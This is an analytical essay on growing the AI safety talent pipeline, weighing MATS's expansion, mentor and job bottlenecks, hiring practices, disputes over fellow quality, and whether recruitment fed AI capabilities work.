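Kidd leads a programme that would gain from faster growth, and he declares this conflict of interest at the top of his post. Bergal's team funds MATS and much of the rest of the pipeline. The supporting statements in her post come from two of her colleagues at Coefficient Giving and two leaders of Redwood. Her team also funds 80,000 Hours, and she gave feedback on drafts of its career guide.

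Kidd and Bergal are not fully independent of each other either. Kidd told Haimes that he tried from the beginning to understand how Coefficient Giving made its funding decisions. He then built a mentor selection committee from the same experts the funder would consult, and the funder gave MATS more money over time. He denied that Coefficient Giving chooses the research, saying it had trusted MATS's process for at least two and a half years. But when Kidd and Bergal agree that a programme is doing well, they may both be relying on the same people's judgement.

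They have also seen more of these programmes than almost anyone else, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Their interests matter most for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Bergal's estimate that her team was several times more impactful than technical grantmaking. Those interests matter much less for Kidd's point about averages and totals.

### More money may be coming

Another commenter under Bergal's post expected a lot more funding soon, from donors connected with Anthropic and from wider public concern about AI. When money is plentiful, the field runs short of good people and projects to spend it on. Programmes take time to set up and produce results, so they would have to start growing before the money arrives.

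Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expects the sum to pass $1 billion soon. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions over the next several years. Both posts are meant to attract grantmakers, which gives their writers a reason to stress how much money is available.

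Expected funding does not always arrive, as field-builders learned when FTX collapsed. If it does arrive, it would strengthen Habryka's worry about applicants who feign concern. A programme could prepare without large commitments, for example by training more mentors and testing its selection methods now, then enlarging its cohorts once funders have signed the grants.

### What short timelines imply

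If dangerous AI systems will arrive soon, there is less time to train anyone. Kidd uses this as a reason to hurry, but having less time also makes recruits who need years of training less valuable. The table shows both effects for someone who starts training in 2026, assuming that their work helps only if they do it before transformative AI (AI that changes the world dramatically) arrives.

| Transformative AI arrives | Useful years if training takes one year | Useful years if training takes five years | Share of useful time lost by starting one-year training a year later |
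|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2030 | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| 2038 | 11 | 7 | 9% |
| 2045 | 18 | 14 | 6% |

The earliest date comes from a commenter under Bergal's post, who expects AI to surpass top human experts in 2028. The others appear in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of rapid AI progress, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. The forecasters are predicting somewhat different events, which explains part of the range.

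Each of them is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's is 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Ord still gave 2038 as his median but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates for transformative AI. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the same project would keep less than half. Ord lists training promising students in AI safety or governance among the slow projects that can have very large benefits, and he thinks people working on AI risk probably do too little of this kind of work. He also notes that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours projects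 that pay off quickly.

Much therefore depends on how long recruits take to become useful. One commenter under Bergal's post said that it often takes less than a year, even for some university students, so short timelines count mainly against programmes for schoolchildren. Another had seen high-school students become useful within a year too. Both were describing successes, however, and Kidd has given the long time needed to train a researcher as one reason why the field needs programmes. If timelines are short, the case for fast expansion is strongest for programmes that train people who already have most of the skills, such as experienced engineers and officials.

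### If AI takes over junior research

AI may also do the work that programmes train people to do. The commenter who expected expert-level AI in 2028 guessed that about half the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability, and would already give less priority to the early stages of the pipeline.

Another participant replied that most of the good people do in AI safety comes from helping others understand the risks, and very little from their research. Newcomers can also use AI to fill gaps in their own skills. The first commenter agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but expected that AI agents would soon replace people with little knowledge of the field, even in the job of managing other agents.

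Employers partly share this view. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They expected that within two to five years their organisations would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with the judgement to choose research directions and direct AI systems. They said senior engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while junior ones often accept it. Teichman presents the results as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, but MATS has little to gain from reporting that demand for many of its own fellows may fall.

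If the employers are right, programmes could still grow quickly but should choose different people. Kidd told Haimes that the easiest gains now come from "amplifiers", who combine some technical knowledge with skill at managing people and projects. Existing programmes mostly train researchers. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 for other kinds of work. It also describes a policy fellowship at the research institute IAPS that drew thousands of applications, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

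## Where the pipeline is blocked: applicants, mentors or jobs

A pipeline delivers no more people than its narrowest stage lets through. Suppose 400 applicants a year are good enough for a fellowship, mentors can supervise 150, and employers have jobs for 60. If recruiters find another 400 good applicants, there will still be 150 fellows and 60 hires. If the number of mentors doubles instead, there will be 300 fellows but still 60 hires.

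Training the additional fellows still does some good. Employers choosing 60 people from 300 may hire better ones than they would from 150, and a few graduates will start organisations that hire others, as Hobbhahn did. But most of the money and mentors' time spent on them would have done more good at the stage that was blocked.

People in the field disagree about where the pipeline is blocked. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that training programmes and founders were the main constraints. Employers told MATS that they lacked senior researchers to supervise new staff. Some experienced professionals trying to enter the field blame slow and overcautious hiring.

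### What the growth rates show

The table compares the growth rates Kidd cites with those of MATS's summer cohorts, which are calculated from their sizes in 2022 and planned sizes in 2026.

| | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to be a MATS fellow (Kidd) | 1.8× | 5.8× |
| Applications to be a MATS mentor (Kidd) | 2.2× | 10.6× |
| Researchers working in the field (Kidd) | 1.25× | 2.0× |
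| Fellows in MATS's summer cohort | 1.4× | 2.7× |
| Mentors in MATS's summer cohort | 1.9× | 7.3× |

If the number of researchers grows steadily by 25% a year, so does the number who start each year. On Kidd's figures, fellowship applications per new researcher therefore rise by 44% a year. Interest in the field is growing faster than the field itself, but the figures do not show why. There may be too few places on programmes or too few jobs, most of the new applicants may not be good enough, or the same people may be applying more often. Growth in applications to MATS has also slowed, from about 1.8-fold a year between Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 to 1.5-fold in the following year.

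Applications to be a mentor have grown fastest of all, so mentors do not seem to be in short supply. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in Summer 2022, but only 27% of mentor applicants for the Winter 2026 cohort. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have room for 80. With enough money and staff, MATS could have nearly tripled the cohort without finding more mentors, if it had been willing to accept all 87.

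### Why good mentors are scarce

MATS was not willing to accept every prospective mentor. Its mentor selection committee judges the quality of each research direction, and Kidd says MATS defers a lot to the committee. The shortage is therefore of mentors who meet a certain standard, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

Jeremy, the commenter who thinks people overestimate multipliers, complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems in technical alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, both of whom he thought did important research, and that dropping them had been a tough decision. He said one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow. Jeremy admitted he did not know the details, but said deferring to a committee was no excuse for getting research priorities wrong. If he is right about the priorities,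 MATS could find more good mentors by changing who judges them.

Accepting a mentor does not guarantee that a place will be filled either. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and they usually want only the strongest, so MATS cannot use a place for someone no mentor wants. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, gives the numbers for Summer 2026:

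| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the initial screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The 63 people who were ranked by a stream but received no offer went on a waiting list. If MATS had found places for all of them, the cohort would have grown by half. That is a substantial loss, but far smaller than one might infer from the roughly 2,000 rejections.

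The number of suitable people was probably higher than 189. MATS used scores to cut the pool to a size that mentors could read, so mentors may never have seen some good applicants. Mentors may also have stopped ranking people once they had enough names to fill their places. The shortage of places seems worse in some subjects. Streams ranked 75 applicants who had chosen the theory track, and 36 of them received an offer, compared with 107 of 147 for the empirical track. Some people chose both tracks, so these groups overlap.

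Many other fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many also accept under 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek's review of published work on hiring and training in the field. For these programmes, neither more mentors nor more funding would lead directly to more fellows. Żurek thinks some governance fellowships may struggle to find people who meet their basic requirements. She also notes that programmes with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, so they may be missing good applicants.

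### How fast mentoring can grow

If experienced researchers are what the field lacks, it can grow only as fast as it turns fellows into mentors. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each mentor takes *m* fellows a year, that a share *q* of those fellows become mentors after *L* years, and that a share *d* of mentors stop each year. If *M*ₜ is the number of mentors in year *t*, then:

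*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*) × *M*ₜ + *q* × *m* × *M*ₜ₋ₗ

In steady growth, the number of mentors is multiplied by the same factor *g* every year. Dividing both sides by *M*ₜ gives:

*g* = 1 − *d* + *q* × *m* / *g*ᴸ

The term 1 − *d* is the share of mentors who stay. The rest is the number of new mentors per existing mentor. It contains *g*ᴸ because the new mentors trained *L* years ago, when there were fewer mentors to teach them.

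Suppose that each mentor takes three fellows a year, 10% of fellows become mentors after two years, and 5% of mentors leave each year. The numbers of mentors and fellows then both grow by about 17% a year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 17% |
| Six fellows per mentor instead of three | 30% |
| 20% of fellows become mentors instead of 10% | 30% |
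| Fellows need four years instead of two | 13% |
| 15% of mentors leave each year instead of 5% | 10% |
| 1.2 fellows per mentor instead of three | 6% |

Doubling the number of fellows per mentor has the same effect as doubling the share of fellows who become mentors, because only the product of the two matters. A programme that doubles the number of fellows per mentor therefore gains nothing in the long run if thinner supervision halves the share who become mentors.

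If the model's other assumptions stay the same, Kidd's target of growing the field tenfold in eight years would take about seven fellows per mentor each year, and the hundredfold target would take about 26. No mentor could supervise 26 beginners closely while also doing research, so hundredfold growth would need another source of senior people or another way of teaching.

The starting figure of three fellows per mentor is close to MATS's ratio in Winter 2023–24, based on figures from Rocket and colleagues. Mentors who applied for the following winter wanted an average of 2.6 fellows each. According to MATS, the median fellow in Summer 2024 shared a mentor with one other fellow. The planned ratio for Summer 2026 is 1.2 fellows per mentor, but MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so a mentor who took part in all three at that ratio would supervise 3.6 fellows annually. The share of fellows who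 become mentors matters just as much as the ratio, but nobody appears to have published a good estimate of it.

The model leaves out mentors who learned their skills elsewhere, though they have mattered a great deal so far. The number of MATS mentors grew by about 94% a year between Summer 2022 and the planned Summer 2026 programme. MATS graduates could not have supplied that many, so most must have come from the rest of the field. That supply will shrink if MATS keeps growing at this rate, since 100 mentors already equal about a sixth of the field's estimated full-time technical workforce. Senior academics and engineers who move into AI safety could become a new source of mentors.

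The model also assumes that fellows can find work. A graduate who cannot get a research job is unlikely to become a good mentor two years later, so a shortage of jobs now can cause a shortage of mentors later. Research managers could increase mentoring capacity by taking over planning and personal support, so that each mentor can supervise more fellows in the same number of hours. Żurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, although someone can be a great one without being a great researcher.

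### What employers say they need

MATS has twice interviewed employers about the kinds of people they want to hire. For a report published in May 2024, it spoke to 31 laboratory leaders, hiring managers and other senior people. Kidd described the results in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2026. MATS sorted technical staff into three types, though many people are a mixture. The second round, Teichman's 23 interviews in late 2025, used the same types and also covered governance.

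| Type | Work | Demand in 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Turn theoretical ideas about AI safety into new lines of research that others can test | Very few employers hired them | Most technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years |
| Iterators | Run experiments and improve methods within existing lines of research | Highest overall | Still strongly preferred, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
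| Amplifiers | Manage people and projects so that others achieve more | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

Kidd gives Shlegeris as an example of a connector and Nanda as an example of an iterator. He thinks employers rarely hire connectors because the good ones are already well known and often lead their own organisations. Interviews with employers are therefore a poor way to measure how many connectors the field needs, because they miss the need for people who would found new research organisations.

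Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable, whereas Kidd thinks amplifiers will probably be the most sought after within a year or two. When a reader asked whether the 2024 predictions had come true, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that the types were still useful but that the emphasis was shifting. Recruiting and training a cohort takes at least several months, so redesigning a programme around either forecast would be risky.

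Teichman's clearest finding was that employers at the time had plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior person can manage only a limited number of juniors well, so employers became extremely selective and looked for people who could work with little help from the start. They relied most on recommendations from people they trusted who had worked with the candidate. Three months in a fellowship can earn a candidate such a recommendation, which helps explain why employers recruit from programmes.

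Kidd gave the podcast a similar account. Hiring managers tell him they have money and a clear need but find it "extremely hard to hire". Before taking someone on, they ask whether the candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others. Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year, and he believed one person there had 18 direct reports.

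Such growth quickly increases the need for managers. Suppose one manager leads ten people, and the team triples from 11 to 33 within a year. If each manager still has ten reports, the team needs two more managers, who must either come from the original ten or be found elsewhere. An employer in this position may reject a capable junior researcher even if it can afford the salary.

The shortages of mentors and junior jobs may be largely the same problem, because mentoring and supervising junior staff both take the time of a few experienced people. Another cohort of juniors would not directly relieve these shortages. A fellowship that teaches people to work independently would help more, even if it had to be longer or take fewer people.

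Other obstacles do not fit this explanation. Some large organisations told Teichman that they had people free to supervise new staff but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. AI companies also use their existing engineers to fill many of the jobs that involve putting safety methods into products, so fellowship graduates have little chance of getting these jobs, however many there are.

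The interviews have limits as evidence. MATS chose the organisations to represent funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits and government bodies, but has not published how many of each it chose. It interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. Employers also have a reason to ask for better candidates rather than admit that their own pay or hiring methods put people off.

In a comment on Kidd's post, Habryka doubted that the types captured much of what matters. He argued that the largest and fastest-growing employers create most of the demand for people to carry out existing plans. The field may still need people who can decide what the plans should be. On his view, a programme could meet the needs of every employer in Teichman's sample without reducing the most important shortage.

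### Too many researchers, too few of everyone else

Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026. If the field's roughly 1,100 full-time jobs grow by between 21% and 40% a year, they will provide about 230 to 440 new posts. If another 10% of workers leave and employers replace them, there would be roughly four to seven graduates for every opening, including non-research openings.

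This overstates the shortage of jobs. Some people complete two fellowships in a year, others return to a degree, and the count of 1,100 misses many people in universities and ordinary companies. But the gap is probably too large for these corrections to close. Many of this year's research fellows will have to wait for a safety job, do something else, or create a job for themselves.

Żurek found that the field needs senior researchers, and she thinks it may also need more information security specialists. An analysis she cites found that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. Organisations struggle to hire senior operations staff, such as chiefs of staff, because they mostly find junior candidates who care about AI safety or experienced managers who do not. Field-builders and grantmakers are also scarce. She had less evidence about governance,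 but some unpublished data suggested a need for people who understand both technology and policy, and for experienced political operators.

She acknowledges that she had been in the field for four months when she wrote her review, and that much of its material came from Kidd, MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Where her conclusions match theirs, they are therefore weak confirmation. She also found no solid evidence for Kidd's view that there are too few founders, though she suspected he was right.

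Some field-builders go further and argue that the pipeline produces too many researchers because it was designed to select them. People learn about the field, meet employers and prove their commitment mainly through fellowships, and most fellowships choose people for research ability. The people they select also have the best chance of getting jobs in management or operations. Żurek makes a similar complaint about founders, who often need a research record before funders will trust them.

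Suppose a field wants the best 5% of managers but admits only the best 5% of researchers. If the two abilities are unrelated, it will reject 95% of the managers it wants. Even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, it will reject about three-quarters of them.

Research experience may be worth the loss when a manager has to judge research. A MATS mentor who commented on Kidd's post could hardly think of an AI safety organisation that had gone well without at least one co-founder very experienced in the field, though the mentor was happy for the other co-founders to lack that experience. This supports research experience for someone near the top of an organisation, but it is a poor reason to put a future finance director or event manager through a research fellowship.

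Employers might also find more people if they searched more widely. Żurek wrote that there are almost no groups outside AI safety and effective altruism from which to recruit experienced field-builders. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because few have "field-builder" in their job title. Another commenter called the claim astounding, since the environmental, labour and social justice movements have decades of experience in field-building. People from those movements would still have to learn about AI safety.

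Programmes have begun to respond by training founders and field-builders. MATS added a track for them in Autumn 2026, and Żurek trained through a similar track at the Astra Fellowship.

### Hiring may itself be the obstacle

A shortage of good candidates is hard to reconcile with the number of people who apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Other posts stayed empty for months despite hundreds of applications.

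Some of those applicants were clearly unsuitable. Recruiters described people who could not discuss the experience on their CVs, and one organisation found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. But one hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance immediately.

Several professionals thought employers were too afraid of making a mistake. One had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations openly preferred an empty post to the risk of hiring the wrong person. That may be sensible when a bad hire could damage a small team, but work goes undone while a post is empty, and this matters more to anyone who thinks there are only a few years left.

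Many of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. Applicants also rarely learn why they were rejected, so they may blame the process for a correct decision. But if hiring is the main bottleneck, fixing it costs less than starting a new fellowship. Employers could share assessments of strong candidates, shorten their tests, or offer the job to the first person who meets every requirement, as one interviewee had seen large technology companies do.

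Some employers in Teichman's interviews wanted more time to observe fellows, because a three-month project may not show who can work independently. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Employers also wanted mentors to write a standard assessment of each fellow, since nearly everyone gets a good academic reference.

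### Data that could settle the question

Applicant numbers don't show which of these explanations is right, because 670 people may apply for a job that none of them can do. Employers could learn much more by recording how long each vacancy lasts, whether the search fails, how many people apply for each hire, and how many of those applicants would have been acceptable. They would need to separate these figures by type and seniority of job.

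| Narrowest stage | How long vacancies last | Failed searches | People who were not hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates | A long time | Common | Few were acceptable |
| Jobs | A short time | Rare | Many were acceptable |
| Senior supervisors | A long time for senior posts, a short time for junior ones | Common for senior posts | Many acceptable juniors, few acceptable seniors |
| The hiring process | A long time | Common | Acceptable candidates appeared early but received no offer |

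Programmes could keep similar records. If a fellowship noted whether each place went unfilled for lack of money, a mentor or a suitable applicant, its organisers would know which to look for next.

Żurek found almost no public data of this kind, particularly for governance organisations. Some of it would be easy to collect. Each time hiring managers fill a post, they could say whether they would have been content to hire the runner-up. Their answers would also help estimate replacement, the chance that someone equally good would otherwise have taken a graduate's job.

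## Whether growth lowers quality or does harm

Critics of fast growth fear that it brings weaker participants into programmes, and that some of them go on to make AI more dangerous. MATS has grown a great deal since 2022, so it is a good programme to check for both effects.

### The dispute over MATS fellows

In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. Habryka was astonished, because he thought the median fellow had obviously become weaker over the last few cohorts and had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it in order to grow. He said that by the end of a recent programme, half the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He thought they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but considered them worse contributors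 to the field.

Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in Summer 2022 to 4.3% in Summer 2025. He added that mentors' ratings of fellows, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, had all risen consistently. He thought, from his own experience, that Habryka's "half" was wrong.

Habryka and Kidd agree about much of what has changed, but not about whether it is good. Habryka guessed that ratings were rising because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill, and Kidd said this was basically correct. Kidd welcomes the change, and is glad that fellows spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they did three years earlier. He also thinks the more theoretical connectors make up a smaller share of each cohort, though probably a larger number in total. Habryka cares little about additional machine learning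 skill and is very pessimistic about recruiting people who do not care deeply about existential risk. He would therefore worry about a fellow who codes brilliantly but cannot explain the risk, even though that fellow would improve Kidd's measures.

MATS's standard has also shifted. In 2023 it told a commenter that it did not plan to select less strongly for people motivated by existential risk. It worried that access to scientists at AI companies would attract people with other aims, and thought it would be bad to admit them. Fellows that summer had to take an online AI safety course before they started, but according to someone who attended in both years, the Summer 2025 fellows did not have to.

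Unlike both men, one MATS mentor looks for fellows who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, whether or not they worry about AI risk. The mentor thought most of the projects at a recent poster session were shallow, and partly blamed incentives, since visible results help a fellow's career more than three months of careful thought.

### What the acceptance rate can show

The acceptance rate may have fallen less than it appears. The 4.3% rate for Summer 2025 is based on everyone who began an application, and a cohort of 98 at that rate implies nearly 2,300 people. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data lists 1,454 applications for that cohort, which gives 6.7%, close to the 7% that Kidd quotes for people who completed every stage. If the 33% rate for Summer 2022 is also based on completed applications, the rate fell about fivefold rather than eightfold.

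A programme's acceptance rate can fall even as its fellows get weaker on average. Suppose 100 people, 30 of them strong, apply for 33 places, and the selectors admit all 30. Strong people then fill 91% of the places. A few years later, 2,000 people, 60 of them strong, apply for 86 places. The acceptance rate has dropped from 33% to 4.3%, but even if the selectors admit all 60, strong people fill only 70% of the places.

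Quality therefore depends on whether the number of strong applicants keeps up with the number of places, which roughly tripled at MATS between Summer 2022 and Summer 2025. The supply of good machine learning engineers who want to work on safety may well have tripled too, because AI became a much bigger subject in those years. The supply of people who have thought about AI risk for a long time probably grew more slowly. One commenter guessed that the early cohorts drew on a backlog of such people, who had already applied before the later cohorts. If so, growth could have raised quality by Kidd's standard while lowering it by Habryka's.

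### Why ratings and coding scores do not settle it

Mentor ratings are the most relevant of Kidd's measures, and Habryka found them the most interesting. But the people giving the ratings have changed: Summer 2023 had only 15 mentors, so at least 42 of the 57 mentors in Summer 2025 had not mentored in Summer 2023.

A change in the mix of mentors can raise the average rating by itself. Suppose mentors who want theorists rate their fellows 6 out of 10 on average, and mentors who want engineers rate theirs 8. If engineering mentors grow from half the total to three-quarters, and each mentor has the same number of fellows, the average rises from 7 to 7.5, even though neither group's average rating has changed.

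There is some evidence of such a shift. A forum commenter counted six mentors working on the basic theory of agency in an early cohort, probably Winter 2022–23, and only two in the latest list, although the total number of mentors had grown several times. Habryka wondered whether MATS had ratings broken down by individual mentor. Such ratings would remove most of the problem, though a mentor who has supervised several excellent fellows may judge later ones more strictly.

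*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned selection analysis, uses mentor evaluations, research plan scores and later publications because quality can't be observed directly. MATS measured each of these with different instruments in different cohorts, so the analysis compares the shape of the results within each cohort rather than their raw levels. This is a good reason to be careful with Kidd's statement that the measures have consistently risen, at least until he publishes them.

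The samples are also small, and mentors' judgements of junior researchers are noisy. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, the overview of that analysis, reports between 76 and 106 mentor evaluations for each cohort it compares. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average ratings of two cohorts with 80 evaluations each would have to differ by nearly half a point for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

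Mentors do score some of what Habryka cares about. According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, they rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. Scores on the last two could test his claim much better than an overall average. They would be less useful if mentors give fellows they like higher scores on every dimension, which the analysis set out to examine.

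Coding scores have a different weakness. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* starts from a puzzle in the Summer 2025 data, where CodeSignal scores reflected something that selectors valued in applicants but that did not translate into better research engineering during the fellowship. The test may still be useful. MATS admits few people with low scores, and those it does admit usually have some other strength that makes up for it, so the relationship among fellows would probably be weak even if the test predicted performance well among all applicants. Even so, a rise in CodeSignal scores is weak evidence that MATS is admitting better research engineers.

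Habryka offered no data. His estimate comes from talking to fellows, and those he met from different cohorts may not be comparable. The Summer 2022 cohort worked in Lightcone's office space, where he would have got to know people interested in his subject. He probably meets a smaller and less typical share of a cohort three times as large.

### What someone who attended twice saw

The closest to a neutral account comes from a fellow who took part in both the fourth cohort, in Summer 2023, and the eighth, in Summer 2025. The fellow guessed that quality had fallen slightly. In the fellow's view, the fourth cohort had a few very impressive people, and the eighth had fewer like them, though it still had some excellent people. The fourth also had more very incompetent people.

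This supports Habryka less than it seems to, because he was talking about the median fellow. It suggests that MATS has become better at rejecting weak applicants and perhaps worse at finding exceptional ones. Another commenter similarly suggested that early fellows, chosen for their interest in a niche subject, may have been slightly worse on average than fellows chosen for coding skill but more varied, so the early cohorts contained more of the very best. The commenter described this as 80% armchair reasoning.

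A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose ability follows a bell curve in both cohorts. The early cohort has 60 people, with an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The later cohort has 98 people, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Early cohort | Later cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expected number below −1 (very weak) | 15 | 9 |
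| Expected number above 3 (exceptional) | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The later cohort is larger and better on average but produces only a quarter as many exceptional people. If a few researchers do most of the valuable work, as several people in these debates believe, Kidd's averages could rise while the programme became less useful.

The fellow thought Habryka's claim about knowledge of AI risk was "sadly somewhat true". Some people in the 2025 cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk. But most were very concerned, and in a poll the fellow ran, a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger. The fellow also recalled that few people in either cohort took the risk extremely seriously. If so, the decline since 2023 is smaller than Habryka suggests, though it may have begun before 2023.

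The fellow proposed giving applicants a closed-book test, with no internet or language model, on questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. If MATS gave every cohort the same questions at the beginning and end of the programme, it would soon know whether Habryka was right about what fellows understand. MATS might have to revise the test often, because applicants would learn to prepare for it.

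Whether MATS should use the answers to select participants is more controversial. One commenter argued that someone indifferent to existential risk can do excellent work against it, for example by building software tools for alignment researchers. Another replied that a training programme has no authority over its graduates, so its best way to influence what they do later is to choose and encourage people with the right motives. Someone motivated by curiosity or pride in their work can satisfy that motive by building more powerful AI.

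This second argument is a better reason to worry about Habryka's claim than the effect on research during the fellowship is. Suppose all 31 fellows in 2022 could explain the risk, but only half of the 98 fellows in 2025 could. The number who could explain it would still have grown from 31 to 49. Growth would have done damage only if the other 49 hindered the work of those who could, or later did something harmful themselves.

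### The recruit who went to OpenAI

Adam Scholl was the recruiter whose clearest success left to work on capabilities at OpenAI. He had joined the AIRCS workshops because he was excited about the multiplier effects Kidd describes. He thought those workshops and 80,000 Hours were the closest things the field had to MATS at the time.

The chemist Fritz Haber is Scholl's favourite example of how hard it is to predict whether work will do more good than harm. Haber worked out how to mass-produce fertiliser, explosives and chemical weapons, and may well have both saved and killed millions of people. Scholl thinks the prediction is even harder when the work is changing other people's careers.

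One case is weak evidence of how often this happens. An abrupt move to OpenAI is easy to notice and remember, whereas a participant who moved into safety research over several years might never have told Scholl that a workshop had helped. Scholl thinks AIRCS failed more by achieving little than by doing harm. The case does show a weakness of surveying participants at the end of a workshop, since such a survey would have recorded this one as newly committed to AI safety.

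Kidd also took from the story that people concerned about AI safety did not yet regard OpenAI as a company to avoid when AIRCS was running. Some companies that hire MATS alumni today could lose the field's trust in the same way, so the number of placements considered harmful can rise years later without anyone changing jobs.

### Whether recruitment produced the AI companies

Concern about AI risk may have done the most harm through companies rather than individual researchers. Habryka first replied to Kidd that the central examples of AI safety founders are surely the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. The commenter under Bergal's post who blamed earlier field-building for these companies concluded that field-building's record was probably strongly negative.

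That conclusion holds only if the recruitment led to the companies and nobody would otherwise have built something similar at about the same time. The companies must also have brought dangerous AI forward substantially, and people must have been likely to use the lost years well. Bergal doubts the last two conditions. She does not think the acceleration was large enough for the world to lose much useful preparation.

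A rough calculation shows why the last step matters. Suppose recruitment brought dangerous AI forward from ten years away to eight, but also raised the number of safety researchers from 100 to 1,000. Researchers would then do 8,000 years of work before the danger arrived, instead of 1,000. Recruitment would look much worse if the world needed time for governments to act rather than more research, or if most of the additional researchers achieved nothing.

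Habryka replied that the early public warnings must then count as a benefit. Scholl similarly said that he can hardly imagine humanity surviving if no one had raised the alarm, and that he expects most early attempts at such a confusing problem to fail.

The founding of OpenAI matters to a funder deciding on next year's cohorts because it shows that one organisation can outweigh a great many ordinary careers. Kidd knows of only two startups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, that sell the simulated tasks companies use to train AI models, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that this business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two. The ratio of 150 to 2 is also less reassuring because three companies may account for most of the harm in the field.

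### How many MATS alumni work on capabilities

MATS and Kidd have given several figures for the share of alumni in capabilities work or at companies. The figures look inconsistent mainly because they cover different jobs and are shares of different groups.

| Figure | Jobs counted | Group it is a share of | Approximate share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (2024 survey) | Capabilities work of any kind | 72 alumni who answered | Unknown |
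| 2% (Kidd, 2025) | Capabilities work at frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models | All alumni | 2% |
| 8 to 1 (Kidd, 2026) | Safety jobs compared with capabilities jobs | Alumni in either kind of job | 10% in capabilities |
| 27% (Kidd, 2025) | Safety work at for-profit companies | Alumni working on AI safety | 22% |

The 1.4% is one person. In a correction to its alumni impact analysis, MATS lists three alumni who chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", two of whom answered too late to be included in the statistics. Counting them would raise the share to about 4%. Their descriptions of their work also show that the category is blurred. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data, another combined pretraining with alignment, and the third was at a startup incubator and described the work as boosting AI safety.

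Kidd gave the 8-to-1 ratio under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, citing data tracking alumni's careers over time. MATS said in its call for Summer 2026 that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If that is right, the ratio implies that about 10% work on capabilities. Kidd's two statements are consistent if 2% of alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs and another 8% do so elsewhere. The figures could also differ because he classified jobs differently or had better data by 2026. Of the 446 fellows MATS advertised in that call, 2% is about nine people and 10% is about 45.

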